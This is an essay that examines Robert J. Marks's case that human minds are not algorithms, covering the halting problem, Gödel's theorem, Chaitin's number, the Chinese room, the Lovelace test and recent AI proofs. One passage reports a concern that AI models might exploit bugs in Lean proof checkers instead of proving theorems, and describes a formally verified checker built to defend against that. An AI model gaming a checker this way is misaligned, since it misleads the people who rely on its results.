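# Robert J. Marks's argument from Turing and Gödel that human minds are not algorithms

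## Who Robert Marks is and the mathematics he relies on

Robert J. Marks II, born in 1950, is an American electrical and computer engineer who argues that human minds do things no computer program will ever do. He is Distinguished Professor at Baylor University in Waco, Texas, and made his name in neural networks, a field whose ambitions he now disputes. In 1991 he and his colleagues used neural networks to forecast demand for electricity. From 1992 to 1997 he edited the *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks*, a journal of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). Brooks's *Baylor Professor Recognized as Pioneer in Neural Networks* (2007) reports that a leading conference later honoured him as a pioneer. He also directs the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence. The Discovery Institute, a Seattle think tank that promotes intelligent design, announced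 the center and his appointment in Mind Matters' *New Center to Explore the Possibilities* (2018). The Bradley Center's *About the Center* page describes its mission as exploring AI "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism", so the center starts from the conclusion Marks argues for. His fullest statement of the case is *Non-Computable You* (Marks, 2022), which the institute's own press published. In a January 2026 letter that still lists the directorship among his posts, Marks (2026) offered an IEEE society a lecture with the book's title and its thesis, that AI "will never possess emotions, creativity, or understanding".

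Marks concludes that computers will never have experience, understanding or creativity, because they can only run algorithms. People have all three, so in his view a human mind is not an algorithm.

Marks relies on mathematics that Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing developed in the 1930s. Nobody seriously disputes their theorems, but the scope of each one needs care because Marks writes for a general audience and sometimes states a result more broadly than it holds.

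### Algorithms and Turing machines

An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that a person or a machine can carry out without judgement. Marks gives a recipe for German chocolate cake as an example and the scientific method as a counterexample. The scientific method is not an algorithm because its second step is to form a hypothesis that explains the observation, and the method doesn't specify how to do that.

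The phrase "without judgement" was vague until 1936, when Turing described a machine simple enough to reason about. A Turing machine has an endless tape of squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, a finite number of internal states, and a table of rules. In Marks's example of a rule, a machine in state 22 that reads a one writes a zero, moves one square left and goes into state 15. The machine halts if it reaches a point where no rule applies, and otherwise runs for ever.

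A function, or a yes/no question about infinitely many inputs, is computable if a single algorithm gives the right answer for every input. "Is this number prime?" is computable because one can try dividing the number by every smaller number greater than 1. The word "single" is easy to overlook, but much of the later discussion depends on it.

The Church–Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can compute whatever any algorithm can compute. It isn't a theorem, because "algorithm" is an informal idea, but the evidence for it is very good. Church's lambda calculus, a notation that looks nothing like a machine with a tape, computes exactly the same functions as a Turing machine. So does every other serious attempt to define an algorithm. Marks points out that a Turing machine might need a billion times as long as a modern computer but could still finish the same computation, and he rightly extends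 the point to quantum computers and to programs that use random numbers. Any limit that Turing proved for his machine therefore holds for the AI systems of 2026. But the thesis is only about algorithms. Whether everything a brain does is an algorithm is a separate question, which none of the theorems of the 1930s addresses.

### The halting problem

The halting problem is the task of telling, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Some cases are easy. A program that prints "Hello World" and quits obviously stops, while the instructions on a shampoo bottle (lather, rinse, repeat), taken literally, never end. Running a program can confirm that it stops but can't rule out that it will stop later, because, as Marks observes, a program that has run for a year may still stop five seconds after that. A halting oracle is an imagined device that answers correctly in every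 case. Turing proved in 1936, in slightly different terms, that no program can be one.

The proof is short. Marks puts it in an endnote, as a few lines of code from a textbook he wrote with William Dembski and Winston Ewert. In words it goes like this:

1. Suppose that somebody has written a halting oracle as a program, H. Given the text of any program and any input, H always finishes, outputs either "halts" or "loops", and is always right.
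2. The text of a program is a string of symbols, so it can serve as an input, even to the program itself. H has to cope with that case too.
3. Use H to build another program, D. Given a program text p, D runs H on the question whether p halts when its input is p. If H outputs "loops", D stops. If H outputs "halts", D goes into an endless loop. D therefore halts on p exactly when H outputs "loops" for p on its own text.
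4. Run D on D. If D halts, H must have output "loops" for this very case, and H was wrong. If D runs for ever, H must have output "halts", and H was wrong again.

Every part of D except H is trivial to write, so the first step, which assumed that H exists, must be wrong. This holds however H works, whether it is ten lines of code or an enormous neural network, because D only calls H and does the opposite.

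In the early 1950s Henry Rice extended the result to other questions about what programs do. Marks says this shows that no algorithm can determine anything non-trivial about a program's behaviour, which is too strong. For example, anyone can find out whether a program is still running after a million steps by running it that long. Rice's theorem concerns what a program computes (for instance, whether it ever outputs a three), and it rules out only a method that works for every program.

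### One method for every case

A problem is uncomputable if no single algorithm gives the right answer in every case. For any particular case, some program still gives the right answer. For example, a given program with a fixed input either halts or doesn't, so if one program prints "halts" and another prints "loops", one of them is right, even if nobody knows which. The same is true of a thousand programs, or a billion, because a single program could contain a list of all the answers. Only a problem with infinitely many cases can be uncomputable.

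In the lecture abstract, Marks compares the limits of computers to the impossibility of trisecting an angle with compass and straightedge. The comparison can mislead because no construction can trisect certain angles, such as 60 degrees, while no particular halting question is impossible in that sense.

Marks uses Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes, to show what a halting oracle would be good for. A beginner could write a program that takes the even numbers in turn, looks for two primes that add up to each (such as 7 + 3 for 10), and stops if it ever fails to find them. The program would eventually stop if the conjecture is false and run forever if it is true. A halting oracle could tell which without running the program, and so settle the conjecture. When Marks was writing, people had checked the even numbers up to 4 × 10^18 (the book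 misprints the exponent as 13) and found no exception, but such a check proves nothing about larger numbers, however far it goes.

Still, to settle Goldbach's conjecture, mathematicians need only a proof about one program, not a halting oracle, and Turing's theorem does not rule out such a proof. Marks grants this at the end of his chapter, where he writes that a proof may yet come. Elsewhere, he wrongly writes as if Legendre's conjecture, that a prime always lies between two consecutive squares, were unproved because there is no halting oracle.

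Marks gives a more everyday example of a question that a proof can settle without an oracle. If you spell out a number digit by digit and count the letters, you get another number. For example, 16 is ONE SIX, which has six letters, so 16 leads to 6. Repeating this always seems to end at 4, which leads to itself. A program searching for an exception would keep running, and Marks gives it to his imaginary oracle. But no digit has a name longer than five letters, so every number with two or more digits leads to a smaller number, and repetition brings any number down to a single digit. Checking the nine single digits by hand shows that each ends at 4, so the search never ends. Marks sketches this proof in an endnote, with a small error that doesn't invalidate it. He says three is the only number that leads to a larger one, but one and two do as well.

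### Gödel's first incompleteness theorem

Gödel's theorem is five years older than Turing's and concerns proofs. A formal system consists of axioms, which are taken as given, and exact rules for deriving further statements from them. It is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that any consistent formal system with mechanically checkable axioms and enough arithmetic can neither prove nor refute some arithmetical statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* states it in much the same way. A University of Birmingham page warns that popular accounts often get the theorem wrong, and its conditions are easy to overlook.

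All of these conditions matter. An inconsistent system proves everything, so it leaves nothing unsettled. Taking every true statement of arithmetic as an axiom would give a consistent and complete system, but no algorithm could recognise its axioms, so nobody could check a proof. As for "enough arithmetic", Cheng (2019), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, states the theorem for systems that extend Peano arithmetic, whose axioms govern counting, addition, multiplication and proof by induction. Gödel had to assume slightly more than consistency, namely that the system never proves that some number has a property while also refuting it for 0, 1, 2 and every other number individually. Cheng explains that J. Barkley Rosser later removed this extra assumption.

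For a given system S, Gödel built a statement G that amounts to "G has no proof in S". Marks calls this statement, the Gödel sentence of S, Theorem X. If S proved G, it would also prove that G has a proof, because checking a proof is routine arithmetic once statements are coded as numbers. The claim that G has a proof is the negation of G, so S would be inconsistent. So if S is consistent, G has no proof in S, and since this is what G states, G is true. Adding G to the axioms gives a larger system that proves G in one line but has a Gödel sentence of its own.

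Marks titles his next chapter "Turing Makes Gödel Simple", and a version of Gödel's theorem does follow quickly from the halting problem. Call a system sound if everything it proves is true. Suppose that a sound system S, with mechanically checkable proofs, could prove or disprove every claim of the form "program p halts". Then an algorithm could decide whether any given program p halts. It would go through all strings of symbols, shortest first, and check whether each is a proof in S that p halts or that p never halts. The search would always end because S proves or disproves every such claim, and the answer would be right because S is sound. But no algorithm decides halting, so there must be some claim of this kind that S neither proves nor disproves.

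If p halts, it does so after finitely many steps, and a system with enough arithmetic can verify those steps one by one. So the only claims S leaves open are about programs that run for ever when S cannot prove that they do. This version is a little weaker than Gödel's. It assumes soundness, where Rosser needed only consistency, and as it stands it does not identify a particular unprovable statement.

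The derivation also needs the arithmetic condition, because S must be able to express "program p halts" as a statement about whole numbers, which takes both addition and multiplication. Marks drops this condition when he concludes that "any system built on axioms will either be incomplete or inconsistent". But Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition only is complete, and Alfred Tarski later showed the same for elementary geometry. Both systems are consistent, and an algorithm can decide every statement in each. Tarski's result is awkward for Marks because Euclid's geometry is his own leading example of a system built on axioms. Marks also compares mathematical axioms to the Ten Commandments and the five pillars of Islam, though he grants that the analogy is imperfect. Gödel's theorem does not apply to a creed, which contains no arithmetic and has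 no mechanical notion of proof.

Marks's other slip is to credit Gödel with a result that Church and Turing proved. It bears more directly on his case, because he needs that result to support his claim about what algorithms cannot do. In 1928 David Hilbert posed the decision problem, which Marks describes as the search for an algorithm that takes any mathematical statement and outputs whether it is true. Marks writes that Gödel showed there is no such algorithm. In 1931 Gödel showed that formal systems of a certain kind are incomplete, but incompleteness alone doesn't rule out an algorithm. For example, a system whose language can express only that things are equal or different, and which has no axioms beyond the ordinary logic of equality, is incomplete because it doesn't settle whether there are at least two things. Yet an algorithm can tell, for every statement in its language, whether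 the system proves it. Ruling out every possible algorithm requires a definition that covers them all, and Gödel had none in 1931. Church and Turing each supplied one in 1936 and used it to prove that the decision problem has no solution.

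## Marks's argument, premise by premise

Marks doesn't number his steps, but chapters 1 and 10 of *Non-Computable You* contain the whole argument:

1. Computers execute only algorithms.
2. Some tasks, such as the halting problem, are provably not algorithmic.
3. People do things, or have experiences, that are not algorithmic.
4. So people exceed any computer.

Premise 1 covers neural networks as well as ordinary programs, because running a trained network is arithmetic on stored numbers. Marks supports premise 2 with the halting problem, Rice's theorem and the problem of finding the shortest program that produces a given file. His examples for premise 3 include the taste of a lemon, the pain he felt when a doctor set his broken wrist, compassion, understanding and creativity.

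### What the halting problem contributes

The conclusion follows from premises 1 and 3 alone. If computers do only what is algorithmic, and people do something that isn't, then people do something that no computer does. The argument doesn't need premise 2, which contains all of its mathematics from the 1930s. It does need premise 3, because premises 1 and 2 together imply only that there are tasks no computer can do, and people may not be able to do them either.

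In his lecture abstract, Marks (2026) compares the limits of computers to the impossibility of perpetual motion. No engine can run for ever without fuel, but it does not follow that people can.

Premise 2 does give the argument some limited support. Before 1936, one could reasonably hope that every precise mathematical question could be solved mechanically, and anyone who believed that would have had little reason to look for something non-algorithmic in people. Turing showed that non-algorithmic problems exist, but he didn't show that anything in people is non-algorithmic.

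In chapter 10 Marks correctly says it is "a mathematical fact" and not "an arguable issue" that the unsolvable problems can't be solved by any algorithm. His claim a few lines later that people display non-algorithmic properties is arguable. In *Will AI Succeed?*, a draft of the "yes" side of a planned debate book, Rapaport (2022) argues that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that any part of human thinking is non-computable. He adds that no such argument is as generally accepted as the halting proof. Marks could rely on strong evidence instead of proof, but then he couldn't claim that his conclusion is as certain as Turing's.

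The word "algorithmic" also changes meaning between the two premises. The halting problem is non-algorithmic in the sense that no single method gets every case right. That sense doesn't apply to a pain, which has no cases to get right. In *Cannot Compute*, a 2023 article in *Salvo*, Marks instead reasons that if nobody can convey the taste of an orange to a man born without taste or smell, the experience is non-algorithmic. This tests whether people can explain something, which is different from whether an algorithm can do it. The halting problem can be explained in one sentence, but no algorithm solves it. Face recognition is the opposite case, since few people can explain how they do it and Marks remarks in the same article that AI never forgets a face. Premise 3 might still be true in some other sense of "non-algorithmic", but Turing's theorem wouldn't be evidence for it.

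### Marks's concession about halting

If people could solve the halting problem, it would be a perfect example for premise 3. Marks cautiously concedes in chapter 10 that they can't, writing that people fail "in many cases" and that the task "currently looks to be beyond the ability of both man and machine".

He is right to be cautious. Turing's theorem is about algorithms, so it doesn't directly apply to a mind that isn't one. The evidence that people can't solve the halting problem is just that they don't. If they could, mathematicians would have settled Goldbach's conjecture long ago.

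Another of Marks's examples is John Conway's Game of Life, in which counters on an endless grid appear and disappear according to four fixed rules. Three counters in a row flip between horizontal and vertical for ever. If you move the right-hand counter one square further out, all three vanish at the next step. Marks thinks it is "difficult if not impossible" to forecast whether a pattern of a million counters will die out. He doesn't suggest that people can make such forecasts when computers can't.

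So premise 3 needs some other example, and the mathematics in the book doesn't supply one.

### From the theorem to the question about people

Marks has made the same transition in public for years, usually by asking a question. Mind Matters' *Are There Things About Human Beings That You Cannot Write Code For?* reports his talk at the Bradley Center's launch in Dallas in 2019. He described the halting problem, asked the question that became the report's title, and replied: "And the answer, I would say, is yes." The center broadcast the talk again in 2021, and the transcript is fuller than the report. In *There's One Thing Only Humans Can Do*, Marks lists understanding, consciousness, sentience and qualia, and calls creativity "probably the most testable".

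Marks's wording had barely changed by 2022. In a radio interview that the center republished as Mind Matters' *Why Computers Will Never Understand What They are Doing*, he told the host that Turing's result was a mathematical fact, not a conjecture. He said one then has to ask, "are there things that humans do that are also not computable?" He again answered yes, and named love, empathy, compassion and anger as the obvious cases. Later in the interview he concluded that if people do non-computable things, then AI will never duplicate everything people do.

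The conditional and the question are both fair, and Marks doesn't claim in these talks that Turing's theorem answers the question. His confident "yes" rests entirely on the examples that follow, but a listener who hears it soon after a proven theorem could easily mistake it for part of the mathematics.

### The Riemann hypothesis

A recent proof shows how little the halting problem limits what computers can help us find out. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to how the prime numbers are spread out. It states that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every input at which the function equals zero has a real part of one half. Marks lists it in chapter 11 among the problems that a halting oracle would settle, because a program could search for a counterexample, as with Goldbach's conjecture. By 2004 Xavier Gourdon and Patrick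 Demichel had checked ten trillion zeros and found no counterexample.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude, without a halting oracle. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. The communities that work on Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of their members had compiled the code. Two separate tools had confirmed that its final theorem was Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof.

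Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months, and thinks that current AI could not have done it alone. That affects how much credit the AI deserves, but not the point about halting, since Alpöge couldn't solve the halting problem either. Turing's theorem doesn't rule out proving whether a particular program halts, such as one that searches for a nontrivial zero off the critical line.

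None of this refutes Marks. He never says that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is impossible, and he mentions the million-dollar prize for the first correct one. He also grants that Goldbach's conjecture may yet be proved. But chapter 11 describes one famous conjecture after another that could be settled by an oracle that cannot exist. A reader could easily get the impression that these problems are out of a computer's reach, which was wrong in the case of the Riemann hypothesis.

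### Knowing about the unknowable

At the end of chapter 12, Marks uses the theorems in a second way, which doesn't require people to solve anything uncomputable. He writes that computers "can only analyze inside the box", while people can step outside themselves, look back in, and "know about the unknowable". His main example of the unknowable is a number that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined.

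Take a programming language whose programs are strings of 0s and 1s, in which no complete program is the beginning of another. Toss a coin for each digit until you have a complete program. Chaitin's number for that language, usually written Ω, is the probability that you get a program that eventually stops. A particular program p of length |p| comes up with probability 2^(−|p|), so

Ω = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over every program p that halts.

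Anyone who knew the first n binary digits of Ω could solve the halting problem for all programs of up to n digits:

1. Run all programs side by side, starting new ones as you go. Whenever a program p stops, add 2^(−|p|) to a running total.
2. Wait until the total reaches the number that the n known digits form. It always does, because the total creeps up towards Ω.
3. Any program of n digits or fewer that is still running will never stop. If it did, it would add at least 2^(−n) and take the total past Ω.

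Marks explains the idea with a story about taxes. Shirley has $4, Goodness has $2, Ann has $1, and others share $1, for a total of $8. Suppose the taxman knows that people have paid tax on $3 in all, and then learns that Goodness has paid on her $2. Shirley can't have paid, because that would bring the taxed amount to at least $6. (Marks uses $5 instead of $3, but his own figures rule that out. If Shirley hasn't paid, tax can have been paid on at most $4.) The taxman uses Goodness's records to learn that Shirley hasn't paid, just as step 3 uses programs that have stopped to identify programs that never will.

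Because no algorithm solves the halting problem, no algorithm can output all the digits of Ω. "Unknowable" is a little strong, since in 2002 Cristian Calude, Michael Dinneen and Chi-Kou Shu worked out the first 64 digits for one particular choice of language. But nobody has a method for finding all of them.

People know from proofs that Ω exists, that it lies between 0 and 1, and that no algorithm lists its digits. Marks writes in chapter 1 that "all mathematical proofs are algorithmic". If so, this kind of knowledge about the unknowable isn't beyond an algorithm.

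Computers have checked proofs of the theorems that Marks relies on. In 1984, Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore published a machine-checked proof that the halting problem is unsolvable. Natarajan Shankar did the same for Gödel's first incompleteness theorem in 1986, and Lawrence Paulson completed machine-checked proofs of both incompleteness theorems in 2013. People planned these proofs and the programs verified the steps, so they aren't examples of machines discovering anything. But they show that stepping outside a system in mathematics means describing it in the language of another system and then proving things about it there, and that a program can do the second part.

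It can do so even when the system is its own kind of logic. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes building one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof. AI models had become very good at finding bugs in Lean's checkers, and some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner therefore wrote a checker that comes with a formal proof of its own reliability. The Lean and Mathlib communities note that this proof shows the checker can't accept a false proof, assuming set theory. Some such assumption is unavoidable, even for human logicians who vouch for Lean, because by Gödel's second theorem a consistent system of the sort his first theorem covers can't prove its own consistency.

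Marks could reply that the machine doesn't understand what it proves. In the 2022 interview with Mind Matters, he said that a computer can add 12 and 13 without understanding what either number is, and he could say the same of a program that checks Gödel's theorem. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, are concerned with whether people understand a proof, rather than whether the machine does. They argue that a proof must give people insight and understanding, which the Riemann proof so far doesn't. That proof would fill about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Mathematicians understand the proof of Gödel's theorem very well, but their understanding doesn't show whether the computer that checked it understands it too.

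The reply may be right, but it no longer relies on the second use of the theorems. The claim is now that people understand things and computers don't, which is premise 3 with understanding as the example. Chaitin's number adds nothing to this claim, because if computers lack understanding, they lack it just as much when they add 12 and 13.

### Random numbers

In chapter 13 Marks adds generating random numbers to his list of things that no algorithm can do. He calls a sequence random if no program much shorter than the sequence itself can produce it. Ordinary "random number generators" fail this test. In one of his examples, you start with 0.5, add pi, and drop the digits before the decimal point, which leaves 0.6416. Repeating these steps gives 0.7832, and so on. The numbers look haphazard, but a few lines of code and the starting value reproduce them all. Marks once ran a simulation for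 a week, ran it again as a check, and got exactly the same results, because the software had started from the same value both times.

The argument is sound. There are far more endless sequences of 0s and 1s than there are programs, so if you tossed a fair coin for ever, the chance that some program could print the whole sequence would be zero. (Any finite stretch is another matter, since a program can always contain a list of it.)

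Quantum physics seems to supply genuine randomness. Marks explains that measuring a quantum system gives a random result, and that work following John Bell has ruled out hidden local causes. Bell's result leaves room for hidden causes that act across distances, so the randomness might not be fundamental. Marks takes it to be genuine, though, and observes that Amazon sells quantum random number generators for less than a hundred dollars.

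This is a serious problem for his argument. If you replace people with the gadget, the premises become that computers execute only algorithms and that the gadget does something non-algorithmic, so it follows that the gadget exceeds any computer. In a narrow sense it does, but nobody would take this as evidence that it has a mind. And anyone can plug the gadget into a computer, which then produces random numbers too.

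Marks could object that the numbers come from the gadget, not the program. He makes this point about starting values, which a program often takes from the computer's clock. But then premise 1 is true only of programs, while the machines that run them can have clocks, cameras and sources of noise. He could instead rely on chapter 1, where he allows an algorithm to include random events such as the dice throws in Monopoly. In that case a computer with the gadget attached still executes only algorithms, but random numbers no longer belong on his list.

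Noise is admittedly a weak way to go beyond algorithms. Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved in 1956 that a machine with access to a fair coin can reliably answer only those families of yes/no questions that an ordinary Turing machine can answer. It therefore can't solve the halting problem, but Marks admits that people can't either, so they have no advantage over the gadget here.

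Marks sees that randomness isn't enough. The physicist Roger Penrose has suggested that quantum events in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside brain cells, are the source of people's non-algorithmic abilities. Marks objects that the bits they produced would be "uselessly random" and would never yield a great novel or the solution to a hard mathematical problem. This is a good objection, but it also weakens his own argument, because it means that something can be non-algorithmic and still have nothing to do with creativity. To separate minds from machines, he needs a human ability that neither an algorithm nor a source of random noise could supply.

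## Are experience, understanding and creativity non-computable?

Marks's candidates for such an ability are experience, understanding and creativity. He supports each in a different way, so each needs its own test.

### The taste of a lemon

Marks's argument about the orange originally used a lemon. You can describe the lemon's chemicals and the mechanics of biting it to a man born without taste or smell, but he still won't know how it tastes. Marks infers that software can't duplicate the taste in a machine either, and he says the same of the pain in his broken wrist.

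But something can produce an experience without describing it, as a lemon produces its taste. If surgeons could give the man working taste buds and the nerves behind them, he would find out what lemons taste like without any further description. Descriptions fail to give him the taste because words are a poor way of causing tastes in anyone, not because he is a computer. He is a human being, with a mind that Marks thinks no computer can match.

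Calling a taste "non-computable" also raises a problem. Computability is a property of functions, so Marks would have to say which function he means, including its inputs and the correct output for each. One candidate maps the acidity of the juice to the strength of the wince, but a computer could presumably work that out, and a wince isn't a taste. The taste itself, like a pain, has no right answers, so it is non-computable in the same sense that a chair is. Marks might reply that this is his point, and that computation couldn't yield experience. That may be true, but it is a claim about the nature of experience.

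Computationalists answer that to taste something is to process certain signals in the right way. On this view, a system that ran the program would taste the lemon, but a man who only read the program would not, just as reading Marks's recipe for German chocolate cake doesn't give anyone a cake.

Listing every step of a program doesn't explain why running it should feel like anything. The philosopher David Chalmers named this the hard problem of consciousness in 1995, and computationalists have no agreed solution. Marks compares people who expect consciousness to emerge from complex code to a boy who digs through a heap of manure because he thinks there must be a pony in it.

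But brains raise the same problem. In the same chapter, Marks describes an organ such as the lungs as "dumb cells collectively doing smart things". A brain also consists of cells, presumably none of which tastes anything, and nobody knows how they together produce a taste. In the abstract of another lecture he offered in January 2026, Marks argues that the mind is more than the brain and cites near-death experiences among his evidence. Anyone who accepts this has a reason unrelated to algorithms to doubt that a machine could taste a lemon.

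### The Chinese room

To argue that understanding is non-computable, Marks uses a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. In it, Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a room full of file cabinets. Somebody passes a question in Chinese through a slot. He searches the files for a card with the same characters, copies out the answer written on it, and passes the copy back. To people outside, he seems to understand Chinese. Marks concludes that computers don't understand what they do either. He calls Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy*, a "humongous Chinese room".

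Marks simplifies Searle's Chinese room by replacing the book of rules for manipulating Chinese symbols with cards that each give a ready-made answer to a question. The cards make the room seem more mindless than it needs to be, and a language model doesn't look up ready-made answers. But Searle meant his argument to cover any program, however sophisticated.

The best-known objection is the systems reply, which Searle discussed in the same paper. On this view, the man is only one part of the room, much as a processor is one part of a computer, so the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's head understands Chinese either. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and that he would then be the whole system and still not understand a word. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then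 contain a second system, which understands Chinese even though the English speaker has no access to it. That sounds strange, but a man who could memorise such a program would be so unusual that it isn't clear how far to trust intuitions about him. I think the reply shows that Searle's argument is inconclusive, but not that the room understands anything.

Even if Searle is right, his Chinese room doesn't support Marks's claim that understanding is non-computable. Searle assumes that an algorithm can answer questions in Chinese as well as a native speaker. If understanding is still missing, the reason can't be that some function was impossible to compute. In 1990 Searle wrote that a digital computer could simulate the operations of the brain, and he denied only that the simulation would thereby have a mind.

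Marks also accepted that common sense might be algorithmic, but said that a machine that simulated it would still not understand what it was doing. One of his examples is working out what "it" means in "I can't cut that tree down with that axe. It is too small." People see at once that "it" is the axe. In 2022 Marks reported that programs did only slightly better than a coin toss in contests with such sentences, though they scored above 90 percent on some standard sets. Language models now handle these sentences easily, but on Marks's view no level of performance would be evidence of understanding. People disagree in the same way over the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. Rapaport (2026) notes in *Has AI Succeeded?* that some people who believe language models have passed the test infer that the models think, while others don't.

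### AlphaGo and Parcheesi

Marks calls creativity the most testable of the traits, presumably because it has visible products. Ada Lovelace, who wrote programs in the 1840s for a machine that was never built, said that the machine could not originate anything. In 2001 Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci named the Lovelace test after her. A program passes if it produces something through a repeatable process, rather than a hardware fluke, and its designers can't explain how it did so.

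Marks applies the test to AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. One of its moves astonished experts, and Marks accepts that its programmers hadn't foreseen it. But he thinks AlphaGo failed the test, because it was still playing Go, as they had trained it to do. He writes that it would have passed if it had done something they hadn't programmed, "like beating all comers at the simple game of Parcheesi" or trash-talking Sedol.

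This test differs from Bringsjord's, which is about what the designers can explain. It also depends on what "programmed" means. In a project for the US Navy, Marks and a colleague had a computer search for rules that would help a swarm of simulated prey, called dweebs, survive longer. To their surprise, one dweeb would lead all the predators round in circles while the others huddled in a corner. Marks says this behaviour doesn't pass the test, but the dweebs would have passed if they had started killing predators. He adds that they never will, because the code doesn't give them that ability. If "programmed" covers everything the code allows, no program could ever pass, so the test is only worth running if the word covers just what the programmers specifically had in mind.

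On that second reading, general-purpose language models pass. Nobody programs them to play Parcheesi, yet they can play it from the rules or write a program that plays it. They can also trash-talk and explain the rules of Go, which Marks complains AlphaGo couldn't do. They won't beat every opponent at Parcheesi, but no human will either, because it is a dice game. Marks could object that their training data included descriptions of Parcheesi, but most human players also learned the game from somebody else.

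### Marks on recent AI

Marks has since become less keen on the Lovelace test. Mind Matters' *The Challenge of Proving Creativity in AI* (2025) summarises his conversation with Georgios Mappouras, who has proposed a replacement for the Turing test. Marks agreed that surprise isn't creativity, since a program can surprise its maker just by being complicated. They also discussed how hard it would be to prove that a result wasn't in the training data. Marks brought up the halting problem again, and the summary ends with a conditional claim like those in his talks, that AI will never fully replicate creativity if creativity involves uncomputable insights.

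In May 2026 Marks responded to an OpenAI model that had improved on a bound Paul Erdős believed to be correct. The problem asks how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In Mind Matters' *What AI Has and Hasn’t Solved Recently in Math* (2026), Marks called the model's work "jaw-dropping". He was even more astonished that OpenAI hadn't trained the model specifically for mathematics. This is quite close to AlphaGo, which was trained to play Go, winning at Parcheesi.

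But he called it "horizontal innovation", which combines ideas that people already have, and reserved the term creativity for "vertical innovation", such as Newton's calculus or Claude Shannon's information theory. He would concede the point when AI had "the equivalent of a true flash of genius", but he had seen no evidence of one so far.

The distinction is reasonable, but it also rules out some of his own examples of genius. His example of horizontal innovation is the intermittent windscreen wiper, which Robert Kearns invented after comparing wipers with a blinking eye. In the 2022 book, Archimedes has a flash of genius when he connects an overflowing bath with the volume of a crown, and Friedrich Kekulé has one when a daydream of a snake biting its tail suggests that benzene is a ring. Each of them also combined two familiar things, so their ideas seem as horizontal as Kearns's.

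A flash is also a person's experience, and it isn't visible in the result. The composers and inventors whom Marks quotes say that ideas came to them suddenly and that they don't know how. That would also be true if the ideas came from an algorithm running below awareness. Marks mentions that the mathematician Jacques Hadamard attributed such flashes to the subconscious.

### The invariant subspace problem

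Anthropic released a harder case on 2 December 2026, in which a Claude model solved the invariant subspace problem. Rotating ordinary space about an axis moves most points but leaves the axis where it is. The problem asks whether something similar always happens in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, which has lengths and angles like ordinary space but infinitely many independent directions. More precisely, it asks whether every bounded linear operator (roughly, a rule that moves points in a regular way and never stretches them by more than a fixed factor) maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero point and the whole space. The model proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator that has no such subspace.

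Antipov (2026) reported in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that the paper is five pages long. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an independent rebuild of the formal version, which three proof checkers accepted. The audit also confirmed that the formal statement was about Hilbert space. That matters because Per Enflo and Charles Read had found counterexamples in other kinds of space decades earlier. Enflo had argued in 2023 that no counterexample exists in Hilbert space.

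In his book, Marks wrote that AI couldn't reproduce the creative flashes of someone like Gauss "without first being given the answers in a batch of solutions". Anthropic's model found a counterexample that expert mathematicians had missed for decades, so nobody could have given it the answer. Marks could call the counterexample horizontal, since it presumably builds on known techniques. He could also say that the model did what it was trained to do, as AlphaGo did, but if that describes finding such a counterexample, it also describes most human mathematics.

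The result is harder to judge by Bringsjord's version of the test. Mathematicians can read the five pages and explain why the operator works, and Anthropic can explain in general how it trains models, but nobody can trace in detail how this model arrived at this construction. Whether the result passes depends on how much detail an explanation needs. By contrast, Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that nobody can yet explain why the Riemann proof works. But a very long, dull calculation can also be unreadable, so this is weak evidence of creativity.

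Some people now look for creativity in asking good questions. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, describes a fellow researcher who said that AI isn't creative because it has never independently come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts. Asking good questions is a different skill from answering them, but people can also judge it by its results, and a machine might do it next year.

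The test can provide evidence against Marks's claim that creativity is non-computable, but little evidence for it. Everything Claude does is algorithmic by his first premise, so if any of its work is creative, an algorithm can be creative. If every program failed the test, this would show only that nobody had written a creative one yet.

Marks can avoid that risk by making his claim true by definition. The book says that creativity is "by definition non-algorithmic", and Mind Matters' *Computer Prof* reports his view that an idea stops being creative once someone reduces it to a formula a computer can use. No program could then be creative, whatever it produced. But he would need separate evidence that people are creative in this sense. Newton's achievements wouldn't provide it, because they don't show whether Newton's brain was running an algorithm.

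Franceschelli and Musolesi's *On the Creativity of AI Agents* distinguishes a functionalist view of creativity, based on the observable qualities of what an agent produces, from an ontological one. Marks needs something like the functionalist view to call creativity testable, and something like the ontological view to say that a machine will never have it.

### "Form a hypothesis"

Marks's example of the scientific method has a simpler flaw. The instruction "Form a hypothesis" leaves out the method, but a step can be computable even when its method isn't specified. "Put these names in alphabetical order" leaves out the method too, and dozens of algorithms can do it.

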